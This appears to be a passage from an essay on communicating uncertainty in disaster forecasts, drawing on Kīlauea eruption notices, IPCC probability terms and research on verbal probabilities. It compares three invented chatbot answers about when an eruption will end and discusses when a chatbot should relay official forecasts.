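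The report should then explain what the estimate is based on, so readers can judge when to stop relying on it. Someone who knew that the Kīlauea windows depended on steady swelling could see in early September that the windows were becoming unreliable. For the same reason, the report should name the signs that would change the estimate, and in which direction, instead of just stating that "we are monitoring the situation."

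The report should also give the time of the next update. The USGS has to repeat its formal notices daily for volcanoes at the highest alert level, weekly at the next level down and every two weeks at the one below that. With a fixed schedule, people don't have to check constantly and can tell when a forecast is out of date.

A schedule does not guarantee a useful update, though. On 20 September, a USGS (2026) notice gave the forecast for the next fountains at Kīlauea as "MONTH XX-XX", apparently because nobody had filled in the template. The section for pilots was much better because it described a highly pressurised summit that was more likely to erupt if the swelling continued. Agencies that use templates should include a version for when there is no date, with space to explain why.

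Finally, people need to know what to do in the meantime. When the observatory gave a forecast window of 8 to 15 April, it also advised people downwind to be ready to disconnect their rainwater collection systems, according to Maui Now's *Forecast window for episodic fountaining eruption at Kīlauea*. Officials can keep giving such advice when they have no window. On 7 October, when there was no forecast, the national park closed 2.1 km of trails because of earthquakes, new cracks and the risk of falling rock, according to Infobae's *El volcán Kīlauea obliga a cerrar senderos en Hawái* (2026).

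### Why words need numbers

Reports often use words such as "likely" for probabilities. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives these words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most readers do not know these definitions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Juanchich, 2024) mentions a study in which only about 6% of people understood "very likely" as the IPCC defines it. People also tend to read "likely" as a higher probability when it describes a severe event than when it describes a mild one.

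Word choice can also change decisions. In an experiment that Juanchich describes, 91% of people would recommend a treatment described as having "a possibility" of working, but only 32% would recommend one whose success was described as "quite uncertain". When the chance of success was given as 30–35%, 58% would recommend the treatment. Similarly, a family that reads "There is a chance that the road will reopen by August" may plan its return, while a family that reads "The road is unlikely to reopen by August" may look for a school elsewhere, even though both sentences could describe a probability of 30%. A report can avoid pushing readers either way by giving both the 30% chance that the road will reopen and the 70% chance that it will stay closed.

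Juanchich nevertheless recommends words whenever precision is not justified, which she thinks is almost always. Her argument is a fair objection to "31.4%", but it does not rule out "about 30%" or "between 20% and 40%". People like to receive numbers even though they prefer to use words themselves, and a forecaster can provide both, as in "unlikely (about a 30% chance)".

A probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is, so the IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The rating depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well studies and experts agree.

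Readers can easily confuse confidence with probability. Low confidence means that the evidence for an estimate is weak, not that the event is improbable. A forecaster could write that a new epidemic will "likely (about 70%) last beyond December", with low confidence because there have been only two similar epidemics. The 70% is the best available estimate, but readers should expect it to change a lot as evidence arrives.

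### Three answers to the same question

Suppose that on 1 August someone asks a chatbot when an eruption will end. It began 60 days ago on the side of a volcano with a long written record, and the person has had to leave a nearby village. Here are three possible answers, all invented. The first is falsely precise:

> "The eruption will end around 9 September. Lava output has been falling steadily, so you can plan to be home by the middle of the month."

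The second is empty:

> "How long a volcanic eruption lasts depends on many factors, including the supply of magma and the pressure underground. Nobody can predict exactly when this one will end. Please follow the advice of your local authorities to stay safe."

The third is useful:

> "Nobody can give you a date, but I suggest planning for the eruption to last at least several more weeks. I estimate a 25% chance that it will be over by 1 September, 50% by 1 November and 80% by next August. By 'over' I mean that no lava follows for three months. According to this morning's observatory bulletin, lava is still flowing. My estimate is rough because it comes from the lengths of 51 past eruptions of this volcano, not from measurements of this one. An early end will become more likely if the flow weakens for several weeks, and less likely if new vents open. The next bulletin is due on Monday. I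 don't know when officials will reopen your village, and they may wait until well after the lava stops. I suggest renting by the month if you can, and not going back for your belongings without permission."

The percentages come from the curve for Etna's flank eruptions since 1670. For an eruption that has lasted 60 days, the chance that it ends within the next u days is u/(93 + u), which gives 25% for 31 days, 50% for 92 days and 80% for a year.

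By the same curve, the chance that the eruption will be over by 9 September is only about 30%. The first answer might be right, but it gives no hint that it will probably be wrong. It presents falling lava output as conclusive, although many eruptions weaken and then continue for a long time. It also assumes that the village will reopen within days of the last lava. A person who relied on it might give up a rented flat in September and have nowhere to go.

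The second answer is true, but it would have been just as true on the first day of the eruption, or for any other volcano. It does not help the person choose between a one-month and a one-year lease. It also does not explain why it leaves out an estimate, so the reader cannot tell whether the chatbot looked for evidence and found none or did not look.

Only the third answer lets the person compare leases. It gives an even chance that they will need a flat beyond 1 November, and a 20% chance that they will need one for more than a year. It also separates the end of the eruption from the reopening of the village, and says that there is no estimate for the reopening. Its main weakness is its length. The estimate comes first because someone reading on a phone in a shelter may stop after a few lines.

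The third answer must also be true to be useful. A chatbot that had not read the bulletin, or had invented the 51 eruptions, would be more dangerous than one that gave the second answer, because the details would make it convincing. A chatbot that cannot find a suitable record should leave out the percentages, explain why, and keep the rest of the answer. It should not use Gott's rule just to have a number.

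### When to pass on an official forecast

If the agency responsible for a hazard has published a current forecast that answers the person's question, a chatbot should normally pass it on instead of making its own. The agency usually has measurements that the chatbot lacks, and people can act together more easily if they all have the same figures. For example, the USGS publishes aftershock probabilities and updates them as the sequence develops, and a chatbot's own estimate is unlikely to be better.

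The chatbot should name the agency, say when it issued the forecast and include any conditions. Official forecasts can go out of date quickly. On 18 September, a chatbot relying on a page from eight days earlier would have given a window for Kīlauea that had already closed. In November the observatory replaced its first window for episode 57 within a week, and Maui Now's *Window for next Kīlauea lava fountaining episode pushed back* (2026) attributed the delay to slow deflation of the summit. A chatbot that cannot check for a newer forecast should tell the reader so. If the official notice reads "MONTH XX-XX", the chatbot should not supply the missing dates.

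A chatbot has more reason to make its own estimate when no agency has published one, or when the official forecast covers only the next few days and the user has to plan for the next year. It should label the estimate as its own and keep it separate from official instructions. For instance, an estimate that an eruption has probably ended is not a reason to enter a closed area, because the authorities may be keeping it closed for a hazard the estimate doesn't cover.

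L'Aquila is a difficult case for this approach, since a chatbot that repeated the official message would have told people there was no danger. It should have attributed the message to the official and added what seismologists already knew, that small earthquakes do not rule out a large one, which is more likely than usual during a swarm. It could also have mentioned that sleeping outside after a strong shock was an easy precaution. But it should not have announced that a large earthquake was coming, as Giuliani did. A chatbot may give much the same answer to thousands of people in one city, so a wrong answer could empty whole neighbourhoods needlessly or keep as many people indoors when they should leave.
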